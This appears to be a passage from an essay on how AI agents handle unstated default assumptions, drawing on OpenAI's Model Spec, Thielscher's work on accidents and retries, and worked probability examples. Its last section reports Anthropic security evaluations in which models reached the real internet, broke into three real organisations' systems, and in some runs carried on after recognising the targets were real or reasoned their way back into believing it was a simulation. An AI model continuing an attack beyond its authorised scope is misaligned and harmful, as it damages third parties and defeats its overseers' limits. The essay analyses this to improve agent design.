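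Published rules don't remove the mismatch if different parts of the system follow different versions of them. OpenAI instructs each model to follow the version of the Model Spec it was trained on and to ignore earlier and later ones. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. A generator and an executor trained several months apart could therefore follow different defaults within one plan, even though both comply with their rules.

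Even the version number may mislead. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training may lag behind changes to the text and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The company in the example would have to test how its executor interprets "delete" as well as read the rules.

### What a shared default set would contain

A default set that all three parts can use needs more than a list of sentences. An entry for the premise about the old copy might look like this:

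```
Default 14
  premise:         after a move, nothing else reads the old copy
  applies to:      internal databases, except payroll
  withdraw if:     the old server records a read after the switch
  then:            keep the old copy and tell the administrator
  may override:    the database administrator, in writing
  last reviewed:   1 October
```

Other entries would define words such as "delete" and "record", set the time zone for all times in a plan, and specify what the executor does after an error. Some would cover permission, for example by requiring that customer records stay in the country. The plan needs only one more line, "this plan uses default set 12". The evaluator approves the plan under that version of the defaults, and the executor stops if it has a different one loaded.

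The entries also need rules about who can change them and how. OpenAI describes its defaults as the model's "best guess" when nobody has expressed a preference. It lets a model infer from context that a user wants a different tone, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults about truthfulness and objectivity. For the database move, the executor could reasonably infer a date format from context, but it should need an explicit instruction before it takes "delete" to mean "erase permanently".

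Such a set would be as incomplete as any list of preconditions, and its entries depend on further premises. Default 14 no longer holds if the old server records a read, but the server won't record one if somebody has turned off its logging. The company can add a default that logging is on, but that default will also depend on something else.

OpenAI similarly compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs interpretation and later rulings. The company in the example will likewise have to add entries after failures nobody foresaw. It will also have to remove some, because if the list grows to thousands of entries, the warehouse manager won't read it, and the published defaults will be no different to her from unstated ones.

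### OpenAI's rules on assuming and asking

OpenAI's rules for its models combine several of the five treatments. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, a model that can't tell what a user wants should give a robust answer or make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. When it is acting for the user and is unsure of their goals, it should lean towards caution and avoid irreversible harm.

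Two of the rules resemble the two kinds of default in contract law. Under the first, a model should fill gaps by assuming that the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and should not ask trivial questions. The second forbids high-risk activities, such as acquiring resources or creating further agents to help, unless somebody has explicitly authorised them, so a user who wants them has to say so.

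Another rule covers instructions that a model finds while working, such as in a file it has opened. OpenAI tells the model to ignore those that clearly have nothing to do with the task and to follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. In the remaining cases, it should act on its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer.

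In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the model to book everything. Before booking, the model says how it interprets the request. It will assume that the user prefers non-stop flights, spend no more than $4,000, and finish within 24 hours, none of which the user had mentioned. In another example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead. Like keeping the old database for a month, archiving reduces the harm from a mistaken assumption but doesn't check whether the assumption is mistaken.

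For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on a scope that states which goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, limits on those tools, the latest finishing time, the maximum cost, and any other details. Every agent that the model delegates work to must keep to the same scope and obey later changes, including orders to stop. A shared scope would prevent some mismatches between generator and executor, but none of the suggested fields is for factual assumptions. The premise about the old copy would be recorded only if somebody thought to add it under "other details".

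OpenAI has since revised the document, and says the update of 18 August 2026 clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The clarification matters for a plan generator because an instruction such as "now that everything uses the new server, delete the old copy" may contain a false premise.

Models don't necessarily follow these rules. OpenAI describes the Model Spec partly as a target, and in March 2026 it published tests to measure how far its models comply. It reports that the later GPT-5 models it tested scored in the mid-to-high 80s. But the tests covered only text conversations, and OpenAI had not yet extended them to models that take actions. The scores therefore don't show whether a model that states its assumptions when it answers a question would also state them before it deletes a database.

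### When to withdraw a default

A default is useful only if the executor knows when to stop relying on it. The clearest reason to stop is evidence of an obstacle. For example, if the old server records a read from the warehouse at 02:00, after the switch, the executor should keep the old copy. The executor can also recheck some premises just before the step that depends on them.

An action that fails for no known reason is harder to deal with, because the failure doesn't show which premise was false. If the comparison in step 2 finds forty missing records, the fault could be in the network, the disk or the comparison program. The executor should suspend every default that could explain the failure if it were false, including those that later steps rely on. If the disk may have lost records, the executor should not delete the old copy in step 4, even though nothing has gone wrong with that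 step.

Whether to try again depends on how long the obstacle is likely to last. Thielscher distinguishes lasting obstacles from accidents, failures that don't normally recur and that no earlier action caused.

Thielscher's robot Robbie treats the first drop of a block as an accident and tries again, but after a second drop it concludes that the block is slippery. A fixed ranking of the individual defaults can't produce both conclusions, because it would make an accident either always more likely or always less likely than a slippery block. Thielscher therefore ranks sets of defaults, so that two accidents together can count as less likely than one slippery block.

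Some invented probabilities show why this ranking is reasonable. Suppose an accident ruins 2% of attempts to copy the database, and on 0.5% of nights a lasting fault makes every attempt fail. After one failure, the probability of a lasting fault is:

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

A second attempt would succeed about 78% of the time. If that fails too, the probability of a lasting fault becomes:

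0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.93

A third attempt would succeed only about 7% of the time, so the executor should look for the fault instead. With different figures, the right time to stop retrying might be after one failure or after three.

The executor also has to consider what a failed attempt leaves behind. Copying is usually safe to repeat, because a failed copy leaves the old database unchanged. If the switch in step 3 fails halfway, some staff may be entering changes on the old server and others on the new one. The executor then needs to find out which staff are using which server before it tries again.

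Thielscher's definition also rules out calling a failure an accident if the executor's own earlier action caused it. If the label program stops working just after the switch, the switch is the most likely cause. Restarting the program would waste time, so the executor should first restore the program's access to the old copy.

### A false premise in security tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that a false premise had contributed to real break-ins. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that provided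 the test environments. In six test runs, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

Anthropic had declared the premise about internet access, but nobody had made sure it was true. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have prevented the incidents. The instructions also set no limit on where the models could search. This omission would have done little harm on a sealed network, but the network was open. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope.

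The tests also still ran despite the false premise, so nothing drew attention to it. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had noticed anything.

The models did come across evidence that their targets were real, and the three models involved responded differently:

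- An internal research model concluded that a system it had entered was real, and stopped. Anthropic still thinks it went too far first.
- Claude Mythos 5 recognised early on that its planned action would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct. It never reconsidered.
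- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and carried on each time.

The false premise explains much but not all of this behaviour. Opus 4.7 had stopped believing that everything it could reach was simulated, yet it still acted as though it had permission to attack. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic writes more generally that the models that carried on did so because they assumed this, but it describes such reasoning in only those two runs. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It was judging its own tests, and at the time it was still discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

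Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which doesn't govern Claude, a model should act as if its side effects will be real, even if it is probably in a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. The instructions in Anthropic's tests described the environment as a simulation, so a model could have thought the exception applied. The rule would protect people better if the model treated such an instruction as a default assumption and dropped it when the evidence contradicted it.

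Mythos 5 also shows why a model shouldn't wait for a contradiction before giving up a default. Almost any evidence is consistent with a simulation if the model can suppose that somebody designed the simulation to look that way. It makes more sense to ask how likely the premise still is and what would happen if it were false. Suppose a model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its network is open to the internet, and then sees something 50 times as likely on an open network as on a sealed one. The chance that the network is open is now:

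(0.001 × 50) / (0.001 × 50 + 0.999) ≈ 0.05

The model would still be right to think that it is probably in a simulation. But a 5% chance of breaking into a real company's systems is far too high, and the model could avoid that risk by stopping to ask.
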